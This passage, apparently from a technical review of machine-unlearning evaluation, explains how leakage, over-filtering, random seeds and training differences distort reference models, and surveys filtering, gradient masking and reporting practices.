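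Cho and colleagues also applied FADE to image generators that each had to forget the style of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh, but the reference's training data left out all three. An ideal reference for Van Gogh would still have been trained on the other two painters, and that training would have shaped its output for "Van Gogh style". The original model was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion v1.5, which had very probably been trained on Van Gogh's paintings. If the references also started from v1.5, they were both over-filtered and leaky. These faults probably didn't change the conclusion, because the distances to the unlearned models (149 to 342) were much larger than those between references with different seeds (about 2 or less).

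### MUSE's privacy-leakage score

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, using 7-billion-parameter models. One of their measures is whether an outsider could tell that a model had once trained on the removed documents. For each document they look at how improbable the model finds its least likely tokens. They then calculate how well this separates the removed documents from similar ones that the model never saw. The result is an AUC, which in their setup is near 0 if the model clearly recognizes the removed documents and about 0.5 if it treats both kinds alike. The privacy-leakage score is

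PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) ÷ AUC of reference.

The ideal score is zero. A negative score means that the model still shows familiarity with the documents, and a positive one means "over-unlearning", where it shows suspiciously little. The reference's AUC appears twice in the formula, so an error in it both moves the zero point and rescales the scores. In this invented example, the leaky reference was trained on copies of some removed documents.

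| AUC of unlearned model | Score with a clean reference (AUC 0.50) | Score with a leaky reference (AUC 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (clean) | 0% | +67% |
| 0.30 (remembers some) | −40% | 0% |
| 0.10 (remembers most) | −80% | −67% |

With the leaky reference, the model that retains some of the documents gets a perfect score, and the clean model seems to have lost far too much knowledge.

Small errors matter too, because Lee, Huang and colleagues count only scores within 5% of zero as successful. Their reference for the news articles had an AUC of 0.47, so a model with an AUC of 0.50 would score +6.4% and fail. The 0.47 may reflect slight differences between the removed and unseen articles that have nothing to do with training, in which case the model should fail. It may also be an accident of one training run or one sample. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying measure can vary a lot between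 random samples of documents. *GROM* (2026) reports a score of −0.22% on the Harry Potter books, which is a difference of about 0.001 in AUC if its reference has an AUC near 0.5. A reference trained with a different seed could easily move the score by more than that.

Over-filtering probably distorts this score less than leakage does. A reference that lacks background knowledge will predict both the removed documents and unseen documents on the same subject less well, and the AUC depends only on the difference between the two groups. For the same reason, the score is a poor test for a reference built by filtering out a subject. If target knowledge leaks in from other documents, both groups become easier to predict and the AUC may hardly change. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests whether evaluators can miss a deletion even when unlearning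 is exact, and reports little separation between original and retrained models in one comparison. Almost any unlearned model will pass an evaluation that can't distinguish those two.

MUSE also includes questions about the removed documents, scored by word overlap. The news reference scored 33.1 and the original model 63.9. One unlearning method scored 31.0, just below the reference, so it counts as a success. If 5 of the reference's points had come from leaks, an ideal reference would have scored 28.1 and the method would have failed.

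For the Harry Potter books, the reference's training data deliberately included a fan wiki about the series. This is leakage if the aim is a model that knows nothing about Harry Potter, but not if the aim is only to remove the text of the novels for copyright reasons, in which case a reference that knows the plots from a wiki is correct. The reference scored 28.9 on questions about the books, lower than the news reference scored on questions about removed articles, so it isn't clear how much the wiki helped.

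### When removed and kept documents share facts

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK around this problem. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as an interview, a feature story and a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 professors of its own. An unlearning method has to remove one document, and the reference trains on the other four.

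| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts shared by all documents | Facts only in the kept documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Nine unlearned models | 24.3–55.1 | 33.5–74.0 | 50.7–69.6 |

Every unlearning method kept too many of the facts it should have removed and lost many shared facts it should have kept. The reference did neither, so it is close to ideal if the goal is to delete a document. It would be nearly useless to a developer who wanted a model with none of the facts in that document, because it still reproduces the facts about the 60 shared professors almost perfectly.

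Mixing questions about facts that only the removed document contains with questions about other facts would hide how much the original model learned from the document. The document describes 72 professors. On a test with the same number of questions about each professor, the reference model would score about 83% and the original model about 96%. This 13-point gap would make it look as if training on the document had made little difference, but the gap is 79 points on the facts that only this document contains. An evaluator should decide which facts count as target knowledge before choosing the questions, and score them separately from the rest.

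Shared facts also affect the privacy-leakage score, which DUSK borrows in a slightly modified form. Jeung and colleagues point out that even an ideal model will not treat the removed document like an unseen one, because other training documents contain many of the same facts. The target AUC is therefore not 0.5 and has to come from a reference model.

#### A reference that answers most of the questions

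Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, write that a model trained only on the retained data is "not a gold-standard oracle". They give three reasons: the retained data may contain information correlated with the removed data, the reference reflects one training recipe, and other equally valid references may exist.

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer multiple-choice questions about images, then made them forget 100 of the questions. In their main experiments, the original models answered 95–100% of these correctly, and the reference models, which had not been trained on them, still answered 77–82%. Khan and colleagues attribute this to inference from the retained data. The pretrained models they started from could presumably also answer many of the questions already.

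With such a knowledgeable reference, an unlearned model can easily score too low. Of the 234 unlearned models, 64 had lost so much accuracy on the retained questions that the researchers classed them as collapsed. Among these, models with lower accuracy on the forgotten questions tended to be farther from the reference's scores, while among the other 170 they were usually closer. Ranking all the models by how few forgotten questions they could answer would have put some of the worst failures near the top.

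The original model and the reference scored only about 20 points apart, so a modest leak would have closed much of the gap. One of the two datasets, MMBench, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with the options in a different order. A random split would have left duplicates of about half the forgotten questions in the reference's training data. Khan and colleagues removed the duplicates first. If they hadn't, and one reference had answered the duplicated questions as well as the original model did, its score would have risen from 81% to about 90%, halving the gap between it and the original model.

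Reordering the answer options revealed a difference that accuracy alone can miss. The researchers trained some models on several orders of the options so that the models would learn the answers' content and not just their letters. On one dataset, the unlearned models then gave correct answers in every new order to 25% of the questions they got wrong in the original order, compared with 6% for the reference. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%, so the effect may not be general.

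### Comparing internal representations

Two models can give the same answers and still process the questions differently inside. Some researchers therefore compare the models' representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer. A common measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. If the rows of *X* and *Y* are two models' representations of the same inputs, then

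CKA = ⟨*XX*ᵀ, *YY*ᵀ⟩ ÷ (‖*XX*ᵀ‖ ‖*YY*ᵀ‖).

The matrix *XX*ᵀ records how similar each pair of inputs is in the first model's representations, and *YY*ᵀ does the same for the second. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match completely, and lower if they don't.

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 random classes from image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.28 million pictures. Several unlearned models were close to the retrained reference in accuracy, but all of them were closer to the original model than to the reference when compared by CKA. The ranking of the unlearning methods also changed under CKA.

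Such a comparison is weak because two clean references also differ from each other. To account for this, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten references with different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with one class removed. They measured the CKA between each pair of references on pictures of the removed class and found a normal range of 0.777 to 0.836.

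| Model | Accuracy on removed class | Mean CKA with the references |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 |
| Another reference, as a check | 0.00% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0.00% | 0.603 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 0.087 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 |

The four unlearning methods in the table look perfect or nearly perfect when judged by accuracy, but all fall far outside the range. The extra reference falls inside it, which suggests that the range is about right. Yong and colleagues treat the test as one-sided, because a model outside the range is inconsistent with retraining, but a model inside it could still retain knowledge that CKA doesn't detect.

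Using ten references accounts for random variation, but it doesn't correct for a bad filter. If all ten had trained on the same leaked pictures, their results on the removed class would have been similar, and the narrow range would have made the wrong standard look precise. An unlearned model that retained a little knowledge of the class would then have been more likely to fall within that range. CIFAR-10 avoids this problem because every picture has a class label, so the filter is as accurate as the labels. Developers filtering biology out of web text can't count on having such labels.

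The relearning test gave less clear results. Models were retrained on five pictures of the removed class, and the test counted the epochs (passes through the data) they needed to reach 90% accuracy on that class. Only seven of the ten references reached it, in 44 to 48 epochs. SSD took 25 to 35, and POUR-D took 15 or 16 in two runs but failed in the third. SCRUB took 4 or 5 but lost all its accuracy on the other classes. Amnesiac didn't recover in any of its three runs, which makes it seem to know less about the class than a model that had never seen it. But its CKA of 0.087 suggests damage more than missing knowledge. An evaluator with only one reference might have picked one of the three that never reached 90%, and would have had no relearning time to compare.

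Khan and colleagues found that, of their 170 models that had not collapsed, 132 were closer to the reference's scores than the original model was, but 159 were further from its internal activations. The original model and the reference may have been unusually similar from the start, because they shared a random seed and 90% of their training questions. The researchers trained only one reference in each setting, and a second clean reference with a new seed might also have been further from the first than the original model was. They also note that distance from the reference's activations tends to grow with the size of any change to a model, whatever its direction.

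### Training a model to match the reference

If the goal is for a model to behave like the reference, a developer could train it to copy the reference's outputs. Lee and colleagues did this in the Korean experiment described at the start. *f*, *c* and the measured gap were all close to zero, yet the matched model relearned Korean faster than the reference at every learning rate they tried. Even with a perfect reference, a gap of zero therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed if the test measures only outputs.

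Copying a leaky reference would be worse, because training would reward the model for keeping whatever target knowledge appears in the reference's outputs. Lee and colleagues showed that starting from random weights removes knowledge hidden in the old model, but the new model would still learn the leaked knowledge from those outputs.

Lee and colleagues also use a filtered model to grade their own unlearning method, UNDO. It adds noise to the weights of an unlearned model and then trains the damaged model to recover the unlearned model's behavior. They measure how robust the result is by its performance *P* on the target after relearning:

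robustness = (*P* of UNDO − *P* of ordinary unlearning) ÷ (*P* of filtering − *P* of ordinary unlearning).

A score of 1 means that the method resists relearning as well as filtering does. Suppose that after relearning, the ordinary unlearned model gets 80% of target questions right, the UNDO model 50% and an ideal filtered model 40%. The robustness is (80 − 50) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.75. If leaks let the filtered model reach 50%, the robustness rises to (80 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50), or 1, and the method appears to match filtering. Lee and colleagues could separate the target cleanly in their language and arithmetic experiments, so this is mainly a warning for anyone who applies the formula to web data.

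### Differences that have nothing to do with the target

A reference model and an unlearned model usually differ in more than their exposure to the target material. Filtering leaves a smaller corpus, and the developer has to decide what, if anything, should replace the removed data. No single choice is right, because "never saw the target material" doesn't specify what the model saw instead.

One option is to train the reference for less time. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model had as much English as their English-only reference but twice as much training overall, and it was then trained further to match the reference. This extra training could explain some of its speed at learning Korean. A model trained on English and a third language, then matched to the reference in the same way, would have been a useful control.

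Another option is to fill the gap with other text. In the arithmetic experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English documents, so both models trained for 1,000 steps. The matched model again relearned faster than the reference, which makes it less likely that extra training explains the Korean result. But replacement text gives the reference knowledge the original model never had. If the text covers related science, as it did in the annealing phase of one Deep Ignorance model, it may help the reference guess answers to target questions.

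The third option is to repeat some of the remaining data, which is how the filtered Deep Ignorance models were trained. If the blocklist removed documents of average length, about 42 billion of a filtered model's 500 billion pretraining tokens were repeats, while the unfiltered model trained on new text in their place. A model usually learns less from repeated text than from new text, though it may remember the repeated facts better.

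| Choice | Likely effect on the reference's score | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Less training | Lower | Too large |
| Replacement with general text | Slightly higher | Slightly too small |
| Replacement with related text | Higher, and some of the text may be leaked material | Too small |
| Repeated text | Uncertain, probably small | Uncertain |

#### Random seeds

Even two references trained on identical data will give different results. Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio over plain probabilities partly because two models trained without the target, but with different seeds, can assign different probabilities to the same answer. In Cho and colleagues' results, when asked about the profession of one invented author's father, one reference gave "a dietitian" a negative log-likelihood of 3.4, and two others gave it 7.2 and 10.6. If these are natural logarithms, the first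 model gave the answer more than 1,000 times the probability that the third did. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers listed the answers to which the first model gave the highest probabilities. Most of the unlearned models were much further from the references, with values from 16 to over 1,700 for the same answer.

Seed differences add random error to the gap, and that error can easily be as large as the gap itself. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between one unlearned model and one reference then has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a measured gap of 2 points is weak evidence of a real difference. Averaging ten references lowers the standard error only to about 1.6, because the unlearned model is still a single run. To get much below that, the developer would also have to train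 several original models with different seeds and unlearn the target from each one.

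## How to build and report a more trustworthy reference

Developers can't eliminate all leakage and over-filtering from a reference, but they can estimate how much each matters, or accept more of one to reduce the other. These options require different resources and serve different purposes.

| Option | Main cost | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Compare references with different filters | One training run per filter, unless public models will do | Shows whether the verdict depends on the filter |
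| Add known amounts of target text | Several training runs | Estimates the score without leakage |
| Lower the filter's threshold | Loss of more harmless text | Needs no extra training run |
| Filter tokens instead of documents | Running a classifier over every token | Removes short passages but keeps the text around them |
| Confine target knowledge to removable weights | Slightly worse general performance | Tolerates target documents that nobody labeled |
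| Train against the target during pretraining | Some damage to related subjects | Makes the target much harder to relearn |
| Use invented facts | They differ from real target knowledge in several ways | Rules out leakage |

### Comparing references with different filters

A strict filter leaks less than a loose one but removes more harmless text. The strict reference will therefore tend to score below an ideal reference, and the loose one above it. If they score 28% and 33% on a target test, and each is wrong in the expected direction, an ideal reference would score between the two.

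| Unlearned model's score | True gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | −6 to −1 points | No sign of remaining knowledge on this test |
| 30% | −3 to +2 points | Undecided |
| 36% | +3 to +8 points | Some knowledge remains |

A claim that knowledge remains should hold against the loose reference, whose leaks make the gap look too small, and a claim that it is gone should hold against the strict one. If even the strict filter missed a lot, however, the whole range of reference scores may lie above the ideal reference's score.

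Evaluators can make this comparison with few resources by using the public Deep Ignorance models, which cover filters of several strengths. O'Brien and colleagues also released a version of their unfiltered model with circuit breaking applied, so evaluators can try the method on a real unlearned model without training anything.

In their results, circuit-broken models scored slightly lower than filtered ones on multiple choice and slightly higher on completion, so the conclusion depends on the test as well as the filter. The four filtered models compared earlier score so similarly on both tests that swapping one for another would rarely change the conclusion.

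That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the filters start from the same blocklist. A document that the blocklist missed is in every model's training data. A reference built with a different kind of filter, such as one that searches by meaning, would be a better check than one built with the same classifier at another threshold.

### Adding known amounts of target text

Developers can also add back known amounts of target text, as described earlier, to estimate what their reference would score if nothing had leaked. We infer this method from the earlier experiments with deliberate leaks, but none of them used the leaks to correct a reference this way, so it remains untested.

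If *L*₀ is the amount of target text that the filter missed and *d* is the amount added, the score is

*R*(*d*) = *R*₀ + *f*(*L*₀ + *d*).

The existing reference has *d* = 0. The score without leakage, *R*₀, is at *d* = −*L*₀, so the developer needs to estimate *L*₀ by auditing the documents that passed the filter. In this invented example, the audit suggests that 4 million tokens leaked.

| Target tokens added | Total target tokens | Score |
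|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 million | 27.0% |
| 4 million | 8 million | 27.8% |
| 8 million | 12 million | 28.5% |
| 16 million | 20 million | 29.5% |

A straight line fits these scores to within 0.2 points and gives an *R*₀ of 26.5%, which would mean leakage added about half a point to the reference's score. The curve 25 + √*L*, with *L* in millions of tokens, fits slightly better and gives an *R*₀ of 25.0%, which would mean leakage added 2 points. Differences between training runs would prevent us from telling which fit is right.

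The straight line and the curve diverge most below 4 million tokens, where the developer has no data. In the experiments with Spanish stories and with deliberately wrong labels, the first leaks had the largest effect, which favors the curve. If the curve is right, a straight line would understate the damage. Starting from the strictest available filter helps because it shortens the distance to zero. Working with odds instead of percentages may also straighten the trend, as it did for chess.

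An error in the audit carries over to *R*₀. If the true leak were 12 million tokens, the straight line would give 25.3% instead of 26.5%.

Extrapolation can fail completely when models learn a fact only after seeing it many times. If the added text mentions many facts once each but the real leak repeats a few of them, the developer will wrongly conclude that leaks are harmless. The added text should therefore resemble the misses found in the audit, including how often they repeat the same facts. If the developer measures only doses large enough for the model to learn the facts, the fitted line may extrapolate to a score below chance, which is a warning that the fit is wrong.

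Even a successful extrapolation doesn't remove what the model infers from related material. If leaked facts are more useful to a model that knows the surrounding science, *f* depends on the related material too. The developer should keep that material the same in every run.

The compute needed depends on how much of the training the developer repeats. Deep Ignorance used about 15,600 GPU-hours for a full run, but it also released checkpoints from just before annealing, so a developer could repeat only that stage, which uses one eleventh of the tokens. Testing four doses with three seeds each would take 12 annealing runs, or about 17,000 GPU-hours, only slightly more than one full run. The target papers behind WMDP-Bio, which researchers can apply to use, would supply about 150 million tokens. But models tend to retain material from late in training better, so doses added during annealing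 will probably exaggerate the effect of text that leaked earlier.

### Lowering the threshold

Making the filter stricter is simpler, and it usually makes sense for a reference because over-filtering is easier to detect than leakage. In a two-stage pipeline like Deep Ignorance's, the blocklist would also have to flag more documents.

General tests are a poor way to measure how much filtering harms a model's other knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi removed documents from a corpus, starting with the most medical, until they had cut 20% of its tokens. In models of four sizes, the loss on general questions changed by 0.10 or less. On biology questions it rose by 0.30 to 0.49, about a third as much as on medical questions.

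O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU, a general knowledge test, with this problem in mind. One part covers 53 topics unrelated to the filter, and the other covers high-school and college biology, which the model was supposed to keep. They left virology and medical genetics out of both parts because these overlap with the filter's target. A similar series of tests, from subjects close to the target to distant ones, would show how far the damage spreads.

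Even an ideal reference would lose some ability in neighboring subjects, so a lower score there may not be a filtering error. Shilov and colleagues expected a model trained without biology articles to do worse on medicine and chemistry, and it did, even though the filter had removed no articles with those labels. To separate this expected loss from over-filtering, the developer could restore a sample of the harmless documents that the filter removed, train again, and measure over-filtering by any improvement.

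### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering tokens avoids much of the damage to related knowledge that a stricter document filter causes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds of a document classifier and a token classifier so that each removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained models with 521 million parameters on the filtered data. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology than the document-filtered models.

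The main difficulty is getting labels, because people rarely mark individual words as target material. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They chose 600 medical features and labeled a token medical if at least two of them responded strongly. They then extended each label to neighboring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter".

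This procedure was too slow for a whole corpus, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier had 224 million parameters and had been pretrained on a large number of medical papers. It reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for one built on ModernBERT-Large, a larger general-purpose model. Running a classifier of this size over all the Deep Ignorance data would add perhaps 1 or 2% to the compute of a training run.

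Developers also have to choose between leaving the flagged tokens in the text without training the model to predict them and replacing them with a marker. If the tokens stay, the model still reads them and learns to predict the harmless words that follow, which may teach it something about the target. In Rathi and Radford's relearning test, to catch up with the unfiltered model, the model that could read the medical tokens needed three times as much medical text as an unlearned model did, while the model trained with markers needed 13 times as much. Replacing the tokens is therefore the better choice for a reference.

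Replacement has a side effect, though, because the reference model trains on sentences with parts missing and the unlearned model did not. The type of filter can also change behavior that has little to do with knowledge. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with markers seldom refused anything else, while the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Evaluators who compare refusals could therefore reach different verdicts depending on which of these models they use as the reference.

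### Confining target knowledge to removable weights

All the options so far rely on a filter to find the target text. Gradient masking relies on the filter less, because the developer deletes the weights that store the target knowledge instead of deleting the text. The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024).

Shilov and colleagues' version treats each document according to its label.

| Label | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
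|---|---|---|
| Target | All | Only the removable ones |
| Harmless | All except the removable ones | All except the removable ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

In their Spanish experiment, the removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. (The token embeddings, which represent individual words, learned from both languages.)

The method is attractive because it also helps with target documents that nobody labeled. Once the labeled documents have taught the removable weights some Spanish, the model relies mainly on those weights to predict any Spanish text. Most of what it learns from an unlabeled Spanish story then goes into those weights too, an effect researchers call absorption.

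Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring the size of the gradients that Spanish and English text produced on different weights. Spanish produced much larger gradients than English on the removable weights, as absorption predicts. But on the remaining weights, the Spanish gradients were almost as large as the English ones, so gradient size doesn't fully explain why the method works. The researchers suggest that gradient direction matters too.

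The results of gradient masking are clearer than its mechanism. In models with 64 million parameters, when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, the remaining weights learned only as much from it as an ordinary model would learn from 0.5 to 2% of that unlabeled text. Larger models leaked a smaller share. On Wikipedia, gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either of the two data filters, and kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the wider filter. It also lowered general performance by as much as losing about 5% of the training compute would.

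#### Modules in larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, GRAM, on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every target domain, and deleting a domain's modules removes most of the model's knowledge of that domain. The target domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

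In their 800-million-parameter models, they also tried removing the labels from half the training data, so the filter had to treat all the unlabeled text as harmless. The filtered model predicted target text as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the GRAM model matched one 60% of the way through. Any serious developer would use a much better filter than one that misses half its target, so GRAM's advantage would be smaller in practice. A score of 60% is also far from ignorance, although much of it reflects general language ability.

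With complete labels, GRAM closely matched filtering at every size. As the models grew, both methods fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed domains. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and didn't test missing labels at those sizes. They say absorption probably explains why GRAM tolerates missing labels, but that this needs direct investigation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in its production models.

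One GRAM run can also replace several filtered models. For five combinations of domains to keep or remove, it cost a fifth as much as training five separate models. For unlearning research, the run produces both a model with the target knowledge and a version without it, which share a random seed and all their training data. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a developer could give the more capable version only to trusted users.

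### Training against the target during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, keeps the filter and adds a second defense. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on medical documents the filter removed, which makes it worse at predicting them. These documents come from the most medical 5% of the corpus, a quarter of what the filter removed.

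Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. A model trained with the filter alone needed 0.10 million. Their model did somewhat worse on biology questions, where its loss was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

The results depend heavily on how the training software handles its running record of recent updates, which it uses to adjust the next update. When the ordinary and reversed steps shared this record, the model appeared to have far less medical knowledge, but almost all of the difference disappeared within a few steps of further training. Performance on biology also collapsed. Keeping a separate record for each kind of step avoided most of these problems.

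Glarou and Jaggi also discuss classifier errors. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model trains on it normally, and the method can counteract what the model learns from it only if the effect of reversed steps on other documents carries over. The effect does carry over to some extent, since the model also got worse at medical papers and exam questions that it hadn't trained against. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, the damage can be worse than with filtering, because the model may train against that document as well as losing it.

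The same classifier also selected some of their test documents, so the test may miss the same kinds of text that the classifier misses. They used medical papers and exam questions from other sources as a partial check. They did not vary the classifier's quality, and they used only one random seed for pretraining.

#### Why these models are not plain references

A model made with removable weights or with DETER has trained on target documents, so it can't show how a model behaves without that training. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter models, half of the target batches updated the shared weights as well as the modules, and training repeated most of the target text about three times. The shared weights therefore learned from more virology batches than they would have in one ordinary pass through the data, although the modules were meant to absorb most of the virology.

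Deleting weights can also cause damage that a model would not have if it had never learned the material. Shilov and colleagues recalibrated their models' output probabilities before most of their loss measurements, because deletion can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to the relevant words. In a sample from *Gradient Routing*, a model with its target weights deleted continues a story about an oak tree with "So one day it got a yummy." A model that had read no stories about trees would probably still write grammatical English. Using the damaged model as the reference when comparing probabilities or sampled answers would mean treating this damage as correct.

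If a DETER model is the reference, an unlearned model that has really lost its medical knowledge will seem to have kept some, and will seem to relearn suspiciously fast. DETER's largest model had a loss on medical questions 4.09 above the unfiltered model's, while filtering alone added 1.27. Leaks in the filtered model explain little of the difference in relearning speed, because a model trained with the more thorough token filter still needed only 0.23 million tokens to relearn.

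Both research groups also judged their methods by comparing them with filtered models, so an unlearning standard based on the resulting models would still depend indirectly on a filter. These models are more useful as products to release, or as a second comparison alongside a filtered reference.

### Using invented facts

Researchers can avoid leakage entirely by making up the target knowledge, as TOFU does with its fictitious authors. The reference model then lacks the facts without any filtering. This guarantee lasts only until someone publishes the facts, because web data used to train later models may include them. A developer training a new model should make up new facts and keep them private.

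Invented facts can also help check whether a reference has real target knowledge. Suppose a developer adds invented facts to the original model's training data, then unlearns them together with real virology. The unlearned model scores 8 points above the reference on the invented facts but the same as the reference on virology. The unlearning method may have worked better on virology, or leaked virology may have raised the reference's score. Because a leak is possible, the developer has a reason to audit the filter again.

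They differ from real target knowledge in several ways:

- A model can't work out an arbitrary invented birthday from other facts, so these tests say little about inference.
- The facts appear only in the documents that the researchers wrote. Real knowledge is scattered across textbooks, forum posts and translations, which is why filters miss it.
- Nothing else depends on them. An unlearning method can remove an invented author without harming a model's grasp of literature, but may not be able to remove virology without harming biology.
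- Most are separate facts, while dangerous knowledge often consists of skills and procedures.

More realistic inventions are hard to make. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their false versions of the target papers failed to teach the models a coherent set of beliefs, because a language model had rewritten each paper separately. An invented science would have to be consistent across thousands of documents.

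Invented documents can also raise scores on real questions, as those false papers often did. A developer can control for this by giving the reference model the same number of documents in the same style, but with different invented details.

### What to report

Readers can't judge a claim about unlearning without knowing how good its reference model is. The table lists the minimum they need to know, with the Deep Ignorance models as an example.

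| Item | What to report | Deep Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Filter definition | What counts as target material, the terms or classifier used, the threshold and the share removed | Reported in detail |
| Recall | How many passed documents someone read, how they chose them, how many were misses and the resulting lower limit on recall | Measured on labeled papers, their rewrites and documents already flagged, not on a random sample of passed documents |
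| Languages | Each language's share of the corpus and the filter's recall in it | An English-language corpus |
| Later training data | Sources for every stage after pretraining, the filter applied to each and any teacher models | Annealing sources and filters listed; no formal instruction tuning |
| Residual scores | Scores with and without answer options, the chance level and scores on neighboring subjects | Reported |
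| Seeds | Number of training runs per filter and the spread of their scores | One public model per filter |

Researchers should report the filter's recall with a count of tokens as well as documents. The chance level should include the reference model's score when it is given only the answer options.

Most developers publish much less than this. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed or how they measured success. According to Casper and colleagues, this makes it hard to explain why some studies found that filtering worked well while one found it ineffective for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. The documents that accompany models often omit basic facts such as the amount of data removed.

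*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored what developers had disclosed about pretraining for 41 models or groups of models, using 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an established scorecard. A language model assigned the initial scores, and both researchers checked every one. The average was 8.9 out of 24. Models with public weights but little public data or code averaged 5.2, while more fully open models averaged 16.1.

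The audit covers pretraining in general, not safety filters, but some of its criteria match items in the table. Of the 27 less open entries, 14 adequately explained the purpose of their data processing, ten explained its methods and six explained its techniques. All 14 of the more open entries met all three criteria. Only two of the 41 entries gave an adequate breakdown of languages. None met the criterion on overlap between training data and tests, although some developers had measured the overlap for selected tests. An entry fails a criterion if its documentation gives too little information, even if the developer did the work.

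Readers also cannot assume that an older report describes a newer model. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases and counted 38 criteria that the newer release no longer met and 28 that it newly met. Llama 3.1 scored higher overall than Llama 2 but lost credit on its language breakdown. OLMo 3 lost credit on disclosure of the other models its development had depended on. Readers would need that information to trace knowledge passed on by a teacher model.

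The removed documents are the one thing developers have a good safety reason to withhold, because a collection of everything a biological-risk filter caught could help someone looking for hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues kept their filtered data private as a precaution. Outsiders can still check the filter's recall if the developer publishes the counts from an audit and lets a few trusted evaluators read random samples of both the passed and the removed documents.
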